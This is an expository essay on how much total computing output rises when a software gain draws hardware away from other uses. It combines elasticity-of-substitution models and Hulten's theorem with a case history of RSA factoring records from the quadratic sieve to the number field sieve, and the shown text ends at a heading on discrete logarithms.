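# Software gains and the reallocation of hardware: how much does total output rise?

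## What happens to a fixed hardware budget when one algorithm improves

A computer's output depends on its hardware and software. A better algorithm (a procedure that reaches the same result in fewer steps) lets the same machines produce more. Their owner may also respond by assigning more of them to the improved job. That job's output is then multiplied by both the gain in efficiency and the increase in hardware.

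Suppose a research institute gives 1% of its computers to a program that tests whether large numbers are prime. A programmer makes the test 10 times as efficient, and the institute responds by moving computers from other work until the program has 20% of them. The program now has 20 times the hardware and gets 10 times as much out of each machine, so it tests 200 times as many numbers. If the institute gave it every computer, the factor would be 1,000, which is the maximum because a program that starts with 1% of the hardware can multiply its share by at most 100.

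The software gain, written k, is the factor by which a better algorithm or program raises output from the same hardware. In the example, k is 10. The hardware budget is all the computing capacity available to divide among uses at a given time, and a use's hardware share is the fraction of that budget it receives. Reallocation means moving existing hardware from one use to another. It does not include buying more or better machines, though in practice the two are hard to tell apart.

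The factor of 200 leaves out what the institute gave up. Its other work, such as the weather models and the payroll, lost 19% of its hardware when its share of the computers fell from 99% to 80%. Working out whether the institute gained overall, and by how much, takes a little more analysis.

### Where the question comes from

Reallocation matters to AI forecasters because many of their predictions extrapolate hardware trends, and such a prediction can go wrong if a software advance also draws hardware away from other uses. *Research topic*, an agenda from AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence for AI forecasting, has a section on whether hardware and software advance more or less independently or whether better hardware encourages better software. Reallocation is an effect in the opposite direction, in which better software changes how hardware is used.

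The group tentatively models the tradeoff between hardware and software with indifference curves, a tool from economics. With the amount of hardware on one axis and the quality of software on the other, each curve joins all the combinations that reach the same performance, from crude software on many machines to clever software on a few. AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) illustrates this with the board game Go, in which a weak algorithm can compete with a strong one if it has significantly more hardware.

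AI Impacts also gives reasons why this picture may not hold. Hardware and software may be too hard to measure for a "level" of each to determine a level of performance. Training data or the peculiarities of one program may matter a lot, and different problems may behave differently. Old software also doesn't automatically make good use of a much larger machine; someone has to design it to. This last problem directly affects the factor of 200, which depends on 20 times the hardware doing 20 times the work.

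One project on the AI Impacts agenda comes close to a test. It would look for applications whose hardware stayed roughly constant for a while and then jumped. The group expected such cases to be hard to find and interpret, guessed that the search would take about 80 hours, and rated the project's value at 4 out of 10.

The usual starting point for data is *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Grace collected performance figures for chess and Go programs, factoring, physics simulation, optimisation, machine learning, and solvers for Boolean satisfiability (the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true). She found that, overall, gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If these were the only two sources of progress, software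 accounted for between a third and a half of it.

The rate of improvement varies a lot between domains. Satisfiability solvers in competitions improved by 5 to 15% a year, while some algorithms for mixed integer programming (optimisation where some unknowns must be whole numbers) roughly doubled in speed each year on modern hardware. In physics simulations, about half of the improvement came from hardware. For factoring, Grace could not tell how much of the increase hardware explained. Progress mostly came in small steps that form a fairly smooth curve over the years, and small, steady gains should cause much less reallocation than one large jump.

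These figures are only modestly reliable. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the range of 50 to 100% "with low confidence" and adds that nobody had updated the data since 2013. For language models, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a post on the LessWrong forum, cites an estimate from the research group Epoch that software accounts for 5 to 40% of progress.

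Estimates of the software gain k can also include the effect of reallocated hardware. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* defines algorithmic progress as better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware, which is k and excludes reallocation by design. But direct measurements of k are scarce. Where Grace did not know which machines people had used, she generally assumed state-of-the-art hardware and subtracted hardware's approximate contribution from overall progress. This works if the application's hardware grew at the general rate. If a better algorithm also attracted machines from other uses, this method counts their contribution as software progress.

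### Two measures of output

Single-use output is what one application produces, such as numbers tested or games played at a given strength. When the application's algorithm becomes k times as efficient and its share of the hardware changes, its output is multiplied by k times the ratio of the new share to the old one. This assumes that doubling the hardware doubles the output, which is roughly true of testing separate numbers on separate machines but much less true of, say, a chess program's playing strength.

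Total output is the combined value of everything the hardware budget produces. Measuring it requires a common scale for valuing results as different as a tested number and a weather forecast. Market prices provide that scale when users pay for their computing. Within a single organisation, the scale is whatever its managers care about, and they may never have written it down.

The distinction between single-use and total output matters because nearly all the striking figures in the history of computing describe a single use. Output in one application can rise by a factor of 200 while total output barely changes. Total output can even fall if managers move too many machines to that application from more valuable work.

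### The total can rise at most k-fold

Total output has a simple limit, no matter how much hardware moves, if two conditions hold. Returns to scale must be constant, so that a tenth of everything is worth a tenth as much, and the owners must have divided their hardware as well as they could before the improvement.

After the improvement, the owners split the hardware in some new way, and the various uses together produce a bundle of outputs, B. With the old algorithm, the same split would have produced one k-th as much output from the improved use and the same amount from every other use, since those programs didn't change. So even with the old algorithm, the owners could have had at least one k-th of everything in B, and by constant returns this smaller bundle is worth one k-th as much as B. If they chose their original split well, its output was worth at least that much. The new total is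 therefore at most k times the old one.

The institute's total output can therefore rise at most tenfold, although number testing rose 200-fold and could have risen 1,000-fold. To reach tenfold, all the hardware would have to go to testing numbers, and tested numbers would have to be a perfect replacement for everything else the institute used to compute. Diminishing returns, where doubling everything gives less than double the value, would make the rise smaller.

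In some real situations, total output can rise by more than a factor of k. One is when a calculation has no value until it is finished. Suppose a calculation would occupy the institute's whole budget for eight years with the old program, so nobody would start it. With a tenfold gain it takes under ten months, and output rises from zero to one finished result, which is an infinite increase as a ratio. The proof fails here because it assumes that a tenth of everything is worth a tenth as much, while a tenth of this calculation is worth nothing. The total can also rise by more than a factor of k when returns increase more gradually, so that users get more than twice the benefit from twice the output.

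A related problem arises when k depends on the amount of hardware. The proof compares the old and new algorithms at the new split of hardware, so the k in the bound has to be the gain at that scale. If the gain grows with the amount of hardware, someone who measures k on a small machine and then moves the program to a large one will see total output rise by more than the bound seems to allow.

Poor allocation beforehand is probably the most common exception. Suppose number testing has 10% of the hardware, its output can replace the output of everything else, and a machine there produces twice the value of a machine elsewhere. Total output is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 = 1.1. A tenfold software gain, with all the hardware moved to number testing, raises the total to 20, or about 18-fold. But moving the hardware without any new algorithm would already have raised it from 1.1 to 2. The 18-fold rise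 therefore combines a tenfold gain from software with a 1.8-fold gain from correcting the allocation. People can easily credit the algorithm with both, because it gives managers a reason to review a budget that nobody had questioned for years.

### A model with free and frozen hardware

A ceiling of k is too loose to be much use when k is 10 and the likely answer is 1.2. To get an actual number, we need to know how easily the output of one use can replace that of another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one use's output falls by 1% relative to the rest, users take σ% more of it relative to the rest. The uses replace each other easily when σ is above 1, as with two programs that forecast the same weather, and depend on each other when σ is below 1, as with a weather model and the software that cleans its data.

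*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) solves a model that fits this problem with few changes. The model describes an economy with many goods, a household that values them with a constant elasticity of substitution, and a fixed supply of labour. Workers cannot leave their industry in one version of the model but move freely in the other. If workers are replaced with computers and industries with uses, the first version describes a hardware budget without reallocation and the second describes one with it.

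Let s be the share of hardware devoted to a use before it improves. If the owners had divided the budget well and returns are constant, s is also that use's share of total value. After the improvement, each unit of its output needs 1/k as much hardware, and users increase the amount they take relative to everything else by a factor of k^σ. The ratio of its hardware to the hardware for all other uses therefore changes by a factor of k^σ/k = k^(σ−1). For example, if s = 10%, σ = 2 and k = 10, the ratio rises from 1:9 to 10:9, and the improved use's share of hardware rises to about 53%.

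Putting these quantities back into the household's valuation gives the factor by which total output rises. When hardware moves freely it is

(1 − s + s·k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

and when hardware stays where it was it is

(1 − s + s·k^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Neither expression is defined at σ = 1, but both approach k^s as σ approaches 1. The table applies the formulas to a use that starts with 10% of the hardware and becomes ten times as efficient. The last column gives that use's single-use output, which is k times the factor by which its hardware share changes. If the hardware were frozen, this figure would be 10 in every row.

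| Elasticity σ | Total output, free hardware | Total output, frozen hardware | New hardware share | Single-use output, free hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.48 | 53% | 53 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 99.9% | 100 |
| perfect substitutes of equal efficiency | 10 | 1.9 | 100% | 100 |

The difference between the two total output columns is the contribution of reallocation. It is zero at σ = 1, noticeable at 2, and very large at 5. With perfect substitutes, total output reaches the k-fold ceiling exactly, because every machine moves to the use that became ten times as efficient. If hardware is frozen, output reaches only 1.9, because 90% of the machines produce the same as before.

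When the elasticity σ is about 2.4, the model predicts that a tenfold gain in one algorithm raises its share of the institute's hardware from 1% to 20%. The institute's total output then rises by about 17%, compared with about 5% if it had left every computer in place. Reallocation therefore more than triples the benefit, but total output still rises far less than the improved algorithm's own output, which grows 200-fold.

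### Which way the hardware moves

In this model, owners move hardware to the improved use only if σ is greater than 1. If σ equals 1, the allocation stays the same. If σ is less than 1, the improved use can meet its users' needs with fewer machines than before, so owners move the spare ones to whatever now limits output.

This is the condition behind the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, an English economist, argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper steam power would have so many new uses. Coal use rises only if demand for steam power grows by a larger factor than efficiency does. Jevons was concerned with total coal use, but a fixed hardware budget keeps the total constant, so the same effect changes only how the hardware is shared. If the budget can grow, spending may rise too, which is why people bring up Jevons whenever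 AI becomes cheaper to run.

Reallocation also raises total output in the rows below σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, the total rises by 15% when hardware is free to move and by 10% when it is frozen. Near zero, where users need the outputs in fixed proportions, a tenfold gain in one use adds nothing to the total if the hardware stays put, and the entire 10% improvement comes from moving machines away from the program that improved. In that case, someone who watched only the improved program would see its output rise just 1.1-fold while its share of the hardware collapsed, and could easily conclude that the new algorithm was a disappointment.

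Low elasticities also limit how much software gains can raise total output. With σ = 0.5 and a 10% share, even an infinite software gain raises the total by no more than 23%. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the same constant-elasticity form to AI research with compute held fixed. For one assumed value, it puts the maximum pace at about 30 times the current one.

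The value of σ for computing is an open question, and it depends on how broadly one defines a "use". Baqaee and Farhi report that whole industries tend to be complements, with empirical studies finding short-run elasticities well below 1 and sometimes close to zero, while firms within one industry tend to be substitutes. The same pattern seems reasonable for hardware. Two programs for factoring the same kind of number are near-perfect substitutes, so if one becomes faster, it should get all the machines. Factoring as a whole is not a close substitute for weather forecasting, and people would still run forecasts if factoring took less computing.

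A constant σ is also a strong assumption for changes this large. Users may be eager for the first tenfold increase in tested numbers, while only a few enthusiasts want the next. If so, σ starts above 1 and falls as output grows, and hardware stops moving well before the point implied by the table.

### Small gains and large ones

Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, showed that a small productivity gain in one sector raises an economy's total output by the size of the gain times the sector's sales as a share of final output. This result is now known as Hulten's theorem. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives the example of a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending. If its productivity falls by 10%, total output falls by 2%. By the same rule, a 1% software gain in a use with 10% of the hardware raises total computing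 output by 0.1%.

This result does not depend on the elasticity σ or on whether hardware is free to move or frozen, even though Hulten counts the movement of inputs between sectors among the effects of a productivity change. In a well-run budget, the last machine in each use produces the same value, so moving one machine from payroll to number testing gains about as much as it loses. A small software gain prompts only a small move, and each machine moved gains only slightly more than it loses. Reallocation therefore contributes the product of two small amounts, which is negligible in a first approximation.

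With a 10% share and σ = 2 again, a 1% software gain raises the total by 0.1000% if hardware can be reallocated and 0.0998% if it is frozen, so reallocation makes no practical difference. A doubling raises the total by 10% with reallocation and 8.5% without it. For a tenfold gain, the figures are 90% and 48%, respectively.

Baqaee and Farhi extended the theorem to cover this by adding the next term of the approximation. For free hardware it reads

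log(total output factor) ≈ s·log k + ½·s(1 − s)(σ − 1)(log k)²

and for frozen hardware (1 − 1/σ) takes the place of (σ − 1). The first term is Hulten's. The second has a plain meaning. If the improved use gains share as it improves, every further percent of software gain applies to a larger part of the budget, so the total accelerates. If the use loses share, each further percent counts for less.

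The second term contains the square of log k, so it grows much faster than the first. Going from a 1% gain to a tenfold gain multiplies Hulten's term by about 230 and the second term by more than 50,000, so a hundred small improvements spread over decades may be a poor guide to the effect of a single large jump. The second term also contains s(1 − s), which is largest when the use has half the budget, because a use with almost none of the hardware has little weight in the total and one with nearly all of it has little left to attract. The second-order formula still underestimates the effect of a tenfold gain. In the example with σ = 2, it gives a total of 1.60, compared with 1.26 from Hulten's term alone and an exact answer of 1.9.

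The correction is large in real economies too. Walmart and electricity generation each have sales of about 4% of American output, so by Hulten's theorem an equal small loss in either would reduce total output by the same amount. A large loss of electricity would be worse than an equally large loss of Walmart, because nothing else can replace electricity. Baqaee and Farhi also estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61%, compared with 0.23% in the first-order calculation. They find that American growth followed the pattern in the rows below σ = 1. Industries whose productivity rose quickly lost share to slow ones that everybody still needed, and this shift took 20 percentage points off productivity growth between 1948 and 2014.

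Two of the theorem's assumptions may not hold in computing. The first is that markets are efficient and well informed. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) proves that the theorem fails when firms lack full information about productivity shocks and some of them carry costly debt. An institute that must commit its machines for a year before learning which of its programs will improve is in a somewhat similar position, so the share of hardware it gives each use is a poor guide to what that use is worth.

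The other is about how outputs feed into one another. Hulten points out that the weights in his sum can add up to more than 1, because some of what a sector produces goes back into production and increases output again. Baqaee and Farhi work through the simplest case, a good that is used to make more of itself. If half the cost of making it is the good itself, a 1% productivity gain raises final output by 2%. The k-fold bound fails here as well, since its proof depends on every use delivering all its output to users and none to other programs. Payroll software meets that condition, but a program that designs better chips or an AI system that writes better AI software does not.

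### Reading a real case

To find out whether a particular improvement caused reallocation, and what it was worth, one needs four quantities:

1. The size of the software gain, ideally from running the old and the new program on the same machine.
2. The hardware used before and after. A convenient unit is the core-year, the work that one processor core does in a year. It depends on the processor, so a comparison has to name the model.
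3. Where the additional hardware came from: other uses, idle machines, new purchases, or just newer chips.
4. What happened to output, in the improved use and, where anybody kept track, in total.

The first, second and fourth can be checked against each other. If output rose by the software gain times the increase in hardware, the simple multiplication holds. If output rose by less, returns to hardware are diminishing or the new program does not run well on many machines at once. If it rose by more, the gain probably grows with scale. Measurements of k are best when the old and new programs are closely related. AI Impacts warns that estimates made over small differences in hardware or software become less valid over larger ones, and running a 1985 algorithm on a modern cluster involves a very large difference.

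The third quantity, the output that other uses lose, is rarely written down but matters most for total output. Taking machines from weather forecasting makes the forecasts worse, while running idle machines only uses electricity. A record computation run on donated spare time can therefore show a huge rise in output for one use while taking almost nothing from the others, so it is little evidence of how an owner with a full schedule would behave.

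Computing records are attractive as evidence because people document them carefully and over long periods, but they are imperfect tests of reallocation because hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a team that spends the same amount a decade later has 32 times the hardware without taking machines from anyone. Or suppose the institute expands from 100 equal computers to 1,000, and number testing goes from using one of them to using five. Number testing then has five times the hardware but half its former share, and an observer who sees only the record would report an inflow of hardware.

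A "tenfold" rise in output can also be an artefact of the chosen measure. Grace notes that progress which slows down by one measure always speeds up by another. With repeated doublings of a chess program's speed, its rating rises by a roughly constant amount each time, while the number of positions it examines grows exponentially.

Selection is the hardest of these problems to correct for. Grace advises treating many estimates of algorithmic progress as optimistic, since people tend to write about problems where progress was fast. She puts more trust in competitions and in problems chosen before the progress occurred. The bias is likely to be worse for reallocation, because records become famous when output jumps, and output jumps furthest when a large software gain coincides with a large inflow of hardware. Cases where a better algorithm let its owners switch off half their machines or lend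 them to another group are seldom publicized.

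## Factoring large numbers: from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. A computer can multiply two 65-digit primes almost instantly, but recovering them from their 130-digit product took months on many machines in the 1990s. The RSA cryptosystem, one of the standard ways of protecting internet traffic, depends on this difficulty. In 1991 the company RSA Data Security published a list of numbers for people to try to factor, and many later factoring records were set on numbers from its challenges. The numbers are named by their length, which is given in decimal digits for RSA-130 and in binary digits for RSA-768, a number with 232 decimal digits.

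Factoring is a good first case because researchers changed algorithms between two records set only two years apart and timed both on the same kind of workstation. All four quantities needed to analyze a case are available, though some are known only roughly.

### How a sieve factors a number

Both algorithms look for two squares, x² and y², that leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to factor. N then divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y), so each prime factor of N must divide x − y or x + y. Unless N itself divides one of these, the greatest common divisor of N and x − y is a factor of N other than 1 or N itself, and computers find greatest common divisors quickly.

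For example, to factor 1649, we can divide the squares of 41, 42 and 43 by it, which leaves remainders of 32, 115 and 200. None of these is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6400, which is 80². So the square of 41 × 43 leaves the same remainder as the square of 80. Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, we subtract 80 from 114 to get 34. The greatest common divisor of 34 and 1649 is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97.

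Nobody can spot such a combination by eye when N has 129 digits, so the program fixes a list of small primes and searches for squares whose remainders are products of primes from the list. Each success is called a relation. Dividing every remainder by every prime would be far too slow, but each prime divides the remainders at regular intervals, so the program can mark those places in one sweep, which is the "sieve". It then looks for a set of relations in which every prime occurs an even number of times in total, because their remainders multiply to a square. To find one, it writes each relation as a row of zeros and ones, with a one wherever a prime occurs an odd number of times, and uses linear algebra to find rows that add up to an even number in every column. Such a set must exist once there are more relations than primes, and each set has an even chance of giving the factors.

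In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, Atkins, Graff and colleagues describe doing this for RSA-129 with the quadratic sieve, the leading method at the time. Their list held 524,339 small primes. They gathered 8.4 million relations, most of them incomplete and useful only when combined. The fourth set of relations they tried gave the factors.

Collecting relations takes nearly all the computing, and it is easy to spread over many machines. Each machine searches its own range independently and sends back the relations it finds, so the number found per day is about proportional to the number of machines. The linear algebra is harder to divide because all the data must be in one place. For RSA-129, it took 45 hours on a MasPar, a computer with about 16,000 small processors.

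### Why the number field sieve wins only on large numbers

In the quadratic sieve, the remainders have about half as many digits as N, and the chance that a number breaks down into small primes falls steeply as the number gets longer. The number field sieve works with shorter numbers. It uses two polynomials that share a root modulo N and computes one value from each for many pairs of whole numbers. A pair counts as a relation only if both values break down into small primes.

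Needing two successes at once is a handicap, and for a small N it outweighs the benefit of shorter numbers. As N grows, however, the two values lengthen more slowly than the quadratic sieve's remainders do, so the newer method eventually wins. Denny, Dodson and colleagues, in *On the factorization of RSA-120*, give both running times. For the quadratic sieve it is

exp((1 + o(1))·(ln N)^(1/2)·(ln ln N)^(1/2))

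and for the number field sieve

exp((1.923 + o(1))·(ln N)^(1/3)·(ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The number 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The term o(1) shrinks towards zero as N grows, but nobody knows its size for numbers of practical interest. If both o(1) terms are set to zero, the formulas predict that the two methods take equally long at about 124 digits. Denny and colleagues call this calculation too simple. Their timings in 1993 put the crossover beyond 130 digits, although an improved program then in development suggested a point nearer 125. The crossover depends on how good the programs are as well as on the mathematics. Denny and colleagues trusted the formulas mainly for predicting how much harder one number is to factor than another, and only if the two differ by no more than about 15 digits.

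### From RSA-129 to RSA-130

RSA-129 is older than the list. The inventors of RSA published it in *Scientific American* in 1977, with an encrypted message and a $100 prize for decrypting it. One of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that year that factoring a number of almost that size would take 40 quadrillion years on a machine faster than any that existed. Atkins and colleagues calculated that a newer algorithm would need about two months on the same hypothetical machine. That is a software gain of a factor of 240 quadrillion, or 24 quadrillion if, as they suspect, Rivest misplaced a zero. This gain is little help in predicting how owners divide their hardware, since nobody would have started a computation expected to take 40 quadrillion years.

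The factorization was complete on April 2, 1994, after a little under 220 days of collecting relations. About 600 people used more than 1,600 machines to produce some 80% of the relations, and several MasPars produced the rest. Atkins and colleagues put the total at 4,000 to 6,000 MIPS-years, where a MIPS-year is the work a machine running a million instructions per second does in a year. They had little faith in the unit because a sieve spends most of its time waiting for memory, which makes a processor's speed rating a poor guide to its performance. The same job came to almost 6,000 MIPS-years on one model of workstation and 1,700 on another.

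On April 10, 1996, Cowie, Dodson and colleagues factored RSA-130 with the number field sieve. *A World Wide Number Field Sieve Factoring Record* avoids the trouble with MIPS-years by giving times for one model of workstation, the Sparc 10. Collecting relations for RSA-130 would have taken 16.5 years on a single Sparc 10 with 24 megabytes of memory for the program, compared with about 120 years for RSA-129 with the quadratic sieve. RSA-130 is also one digit longer, which by the first formula would have made it about 25% harder for the quadratic sieve, so the software gain k is about 9.

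The gain depended on memory. The new program needed 14.5 years on machines with 48 megabytes and 32 years on machines with 12 megabytes, so owners of small machines gained about half as much as owners of large ones. The linear algebra also became harder. The new matrix had about seven times as many rows and columns as the old one, and solving it took 67.5 processor-hours on a Cray C90 supercomputer.

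Measured in Sparc 10 time, the new record took about a seventh of the computing used for the previous one, though the job was 25% harder. This fits a ninefold software gain. At the 35 MIPS that Atkins and colleagues assign to a Sparc 10, the new record took about 580 MIPS-years. The team first reported 500, and later postings by its members suggest nearer 1,000.

Volunteers did most of the work in the 1994 project, but their share then fell. *RSA-130 Falls to NFS* (Lenstra, 1996) reports that volunteers who signed up through the web collected only 17% of the relations, while Lehigh University and the CWI research institute in Amsterdam collected 28% each and the company Bellcore collected 19%. With the improved algorithm, the organisers needed less outside help and left most of the machines they had previously borrowed to their owners.

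This outflow of hardware resembles the rows below σ = 1 in the model, where users take roughly the output they wanted and release hardware. It is weak evidence about what people wanted, because the target was already fixed. RSA-130 was the smallest number left on the list, and the next was RSA-140.

### What larger numbers cost

Cowie and colleagues expected the number field sieve's advantage to grow for longer numbers. They estimated that a 512-bit (155-digit) number, then a common size for encryption keys, would take the quadratic sieve about 100 times as long as RSA-129, but the number field sieve only about 30 times as long as RSA-130. The software gain at 155 digits would therefore exceed 20. This gain is scale-dependent, meaning it grows as more hardware is used, because owners need more hardware to attempt the longer numbers where the new method does best.

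Cavallar, Dodson and colleagues finished RSA-140 in February 1999, and a team with many of the same members completed RSA-155 in August. *Factorization of a 512-bits RSA key using the Number Field Sieve* reports an effort of 8,000 MIPS-years for RSA-155, about four times that for RSA-140. In 1994 Atkins and colleagues had estimated that a number of this size would take their quadratic sieve program at least 500,000 MIPS-years. On these figures, the software gain had reached a factor of at least 60. The gain grew partly because the number was longer and partly because the number field sieve program had improved further.

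By 1999, the people who factored numbers had used up the computation saved by the number field sieve. RSA-155 was 26 digits longer than RSA-129, and factoring it took more MIPS-years. This seems like the response Jevons would have predicted, but the factorers did not necessarily use a larger share of the world's computers, since MIPS-years were much cheaper in 1999 than in 1994.

### Did spending stay level?

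AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* covers a longer period. It reports that the hardware used in record factorizations rose about ten-thousand-fold between 1990 and 2010, roughly in line with falling hardware prices. AI Impacts infers that the records show about how many digits people can factor "at a fixed expense". If so, better algorithms let people factor longer numbers but attracted little extra spending, and little hardware was reallocated.

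The figures behind this inference do not quite match. AI Impacts estimates that the computing a dollar buys rose about tenfold every four years, or 100,000-fold over the two decades. At that rate, 10,000 times the computing would cost a tenth of what the original computing did. The table applies the same price trend to individual records. Like Grace, it counts a year on a 1 GHz processor as 1,000 MIPS-years.

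| Number | Date | Method | Computing, in MIPS-years | Estimated cost, RSA-129 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 digits | January 1991 | quadratic sieve | 400 | 0.5 |
| RSA-120 | June 1993 | quadratic sieve | 825 | 0.3 |
| RSA-129 | April 1994 | quadratic sieve | 5,000 | 1 |
| RSA-130 | April 1996 | number field sieve | 580–1,000 | 0.04–0.06 |
| RSA-155 | August 1999 | number field sieve | 8,000 | 0.07 |
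| RSA-200 | May 2005 | number field sieve | 120,000 | 0.04 |
| RSA-768 | December 2009 | number field sieve | 3.3 million | 0.08 |

The last two rows cover only the collection of relations. For RSA-200, the Wikinews report *Two hundred digit number factored* gives 55 years on a 2.2 GHz Opteron processor. For RSA-768, AI Impacts quotes the team's estimate of about 1,500 years on the same type of processor.

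On these estimates, spending peaked with RSA-129, fell by a factor of about 15 to 30 when the number field sieve replaced the quadratic sieve, and then stayed roughly constant for 13 years while the numbers being factored grew by about 100 digits. The new algorithm appears to have lowered spending, and cheaper hardware then made possible most of the later growth in the size of the numbers.

This result depends heavily on the price trend. If the computing a dollar buys had grown tenfold every five years instead of every four, spending would have risen six- to tenfold after 1996, but RSA-768 would still have cost only about half as much as RSA-129 did in 1994. If the world's total spending on computers grew over the period, level spending on factoring would also mean that factoring's share of hardware shrank.

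The 1994 volunteer effort to factor RSA-129 is the main exception to the idea of a fixed expense. Nobody bought machines for it, so computer prices are a poor guide to what it cost. AI Impacts lists borrowed internet hardware among the things still to investigate. Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered* reports that some of the university's mathematics faculty took part, using their desktop computers during off-hours. The web software for RSA-130 could put workstations to sleep and wake them on a day and night schedule, to disturb their owners as little as possible. Both efforts therefore took almost no computing time from other uses.

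RSA-120 and RSA-129 were both factored with the quadratic sieve, less than a year apart, but RSA-129 took six times as much computing. For RSA-120, Denny and colleagues had chosen to use workstations and a MasPar at four sites instead of anonymous volunteers. For RSA-129, the organisers recruited volunteers over the internet, as they had for the 116-digit record. The largest influx of outside hardware in this history therefore came from a decision about recruitment, with hardly any change in software.

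### The missing time limit

Grace says the contributions of hardware and software are hard to separate in factoring because nobody ever set a time limit. A team that wants twice as much computing can use twice as many machines or wait twice as long, and the total in MIPS-years is the same either way.

A rise in computing per record can look like an inflow of machines when the same machines ran for longer. Denny and colleagues collected relations for 82 days, so their 825 MIPS-years correspond to about 3,700 MIPS running at any one time. RSA-129 took almost 220 days, which works out at about 8,300 MIPS. Between these two records, the computing rose sixfold but the hardware in use rose only 2.3-fold, and the longer run accounts for the rest. For RSA-768, collecting relations took almost two years.

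To get round the problem, Grace suggests working out how fast the computing required should grow with the number of digits and measuring progress against that, though she found it difficult to settle on a reasonable expectation. The running-time formula provides a rough one. With o(1) set to zero, RSA-768 should be about 28 times as hard as RSA-200, and it took about 27 times as long on the same type of processor. This suggests that there was almost no software gain between 2005 and 2009, and that the jump of 32 digits, the largest in the AI Impacts series, came almost entirely from hardware and longer running times. The estimate is shaky, since 32 digits is twice the range over which Denny and colleagues trusted such comparisons, and one of the two timings comes from a news report.

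The number of digits in the record is a poor measure of software progress. The change of algorithm in 1996 multiplied efficiency by about 9 but raised the record by only one digit, while in 2009 the record rose by 32 digits with little visible change in efficiency.

### The comparison on identical processors

The next record came ten years later, in December 2019, when Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues factored RSA-240 in 953 core-years on Intel Xeon Gold 6130 processors (*Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, 2020). RSA-768, a shorter number, had taken about 1,500 core-years, according to Thomé (*Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography*, 2024). But that figure is for slower processors, and Boudot and colleagues write that a comparison with RSA-768 "would have very limited meaning". They made a better comparison with a second calculation.

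Besides factoring RSA-240, the team computed a discrete logarithm modulo a prime of the same size. This means finding the exponent x, given g, the prime p and the remainder when g^x is divided by p. The number field sieve also solves this problem when p is large, whereas researchers found quite different shortcuts for fields of small characteristic. The calculation took 3,177 core-years, about 2,400 of them spent collecting relations. For the previous record, set in 2016 with a 768-bit prime, collecting relations took about 4,000 core-years on Intel Xeon E5-2660 processors.

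Boudot and colleagues had processors of exactly that model. They ran their own program on them and found that the new, larger problem would have needed only about 3,100 core-years on that hardware. According to the announcement that Schneier (2019) reposted in *RSA-240 Factored*, they wanted to measure how much of the saving "can be attributed to Moore's law", the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips.

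The hardware is the same, so the software gain, k, can be calculated directly. The new problem is about 2.25 times as hard as the old one, according to the running-time formula. The old program would have taken 2.25 × 4,000 = 9,000 core-years, and the new one takes 3,100, so k is about 2.9. The newer processors finished the same step in 2,400 core-years, so each of their cores was only about 1.3 times as fast. Thomé, a member of the team, concludes that "progress is not about Moore's law". That is right for a single core, but how much computing a hardware budget buys also depends on the price per core, which the experiment did not measure.

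The estimate also covers only the collection of relations, about three quarters of the work, and concerns the discrete logarithm. No equivalent test exists for RSA-240 itself. The factor of 2.25 comes from a formula with o(1) set to zero, which Thomé calls dangerous over long ranges, particularly because of jumps when the best degree for the polynomials changes. Here the gap is only eight digits and both teams used polynomials of the same degrees, so the comparison avoids the worst of these problems.

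The same team factored RSA-250 in February 2020, with the same software and similar settings. It took about 2,700 core-years on the reference processor, or 2.8 times as many as RSA-240, which is close to the formula's ratio of 2.7. At this size, a threefold software gain therefore lets the same hardware factor numbers about ten digits longer.

Most of the gain came from choosing better settings and applying known techniques rather than from a new algorithm. Boudot and colleagues built a simulator that ran the sieve on a small sample, generated artificial relations with similar properties, and predicted the size of the final matrix. For the discrete logarithm, the prediction was within 10% of the true size. The simulator let them compare many settings before committing a supercomputer to one. They also used techniques that specialists had known for years but seldom applied at this scale, such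 as testing candidates for small factors in large batches. Such gains arrive gradually and receive little publicity, so an owner has no obvious moment to reconsider how to divide the hardware.

This time the team used supercomputers and servers instead of idle desktops. It had 32 million hours on Juwels, a German supercomputer, from PRACE, which allocates European supercomputer time. It also used a French research network called Grid'5000, a university computing centre in Lorraine, and servers at the University of Pennsylvania that Cisco had donated. If the Juwels hours are core-hours, they amount to about 3,650 core-years, close to the 4,130 that RSA-240 and the discrete logarithm took together. Other scientists could have used that time, so this is closer to true reallocation than anything in 1994. But nothing in the team's account suggests that better software won them the allocation,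 although it did determine how large a number they could attempt with it.

The team that factored RSA-240 used almost three times as much computing to factor RSA-250 three months later, without a new software gain. This could be a delayed response to RSA-240 needing less computing than expected, though the team does not describe it that way.

Nobody has announced a larger factorization than RSA-250, which was still at the top of the list *Integer Factoring Records* in January 2026. Thomé expects few further records with the number field sieve, although collecting relations "scales at will" and the linear algebra runs well on more than 8,000 cores. Most of the obstacles he names are outside the algorithm. Academic teams piece together computing time from many places, and he doubts that this approach can go much further. A record also takes an enormous amount of work to produce a paper or two,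 and critics object to the energy it uses.

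## Discrete logarithms, 2012 to 2019: a sudden algorithmic advance

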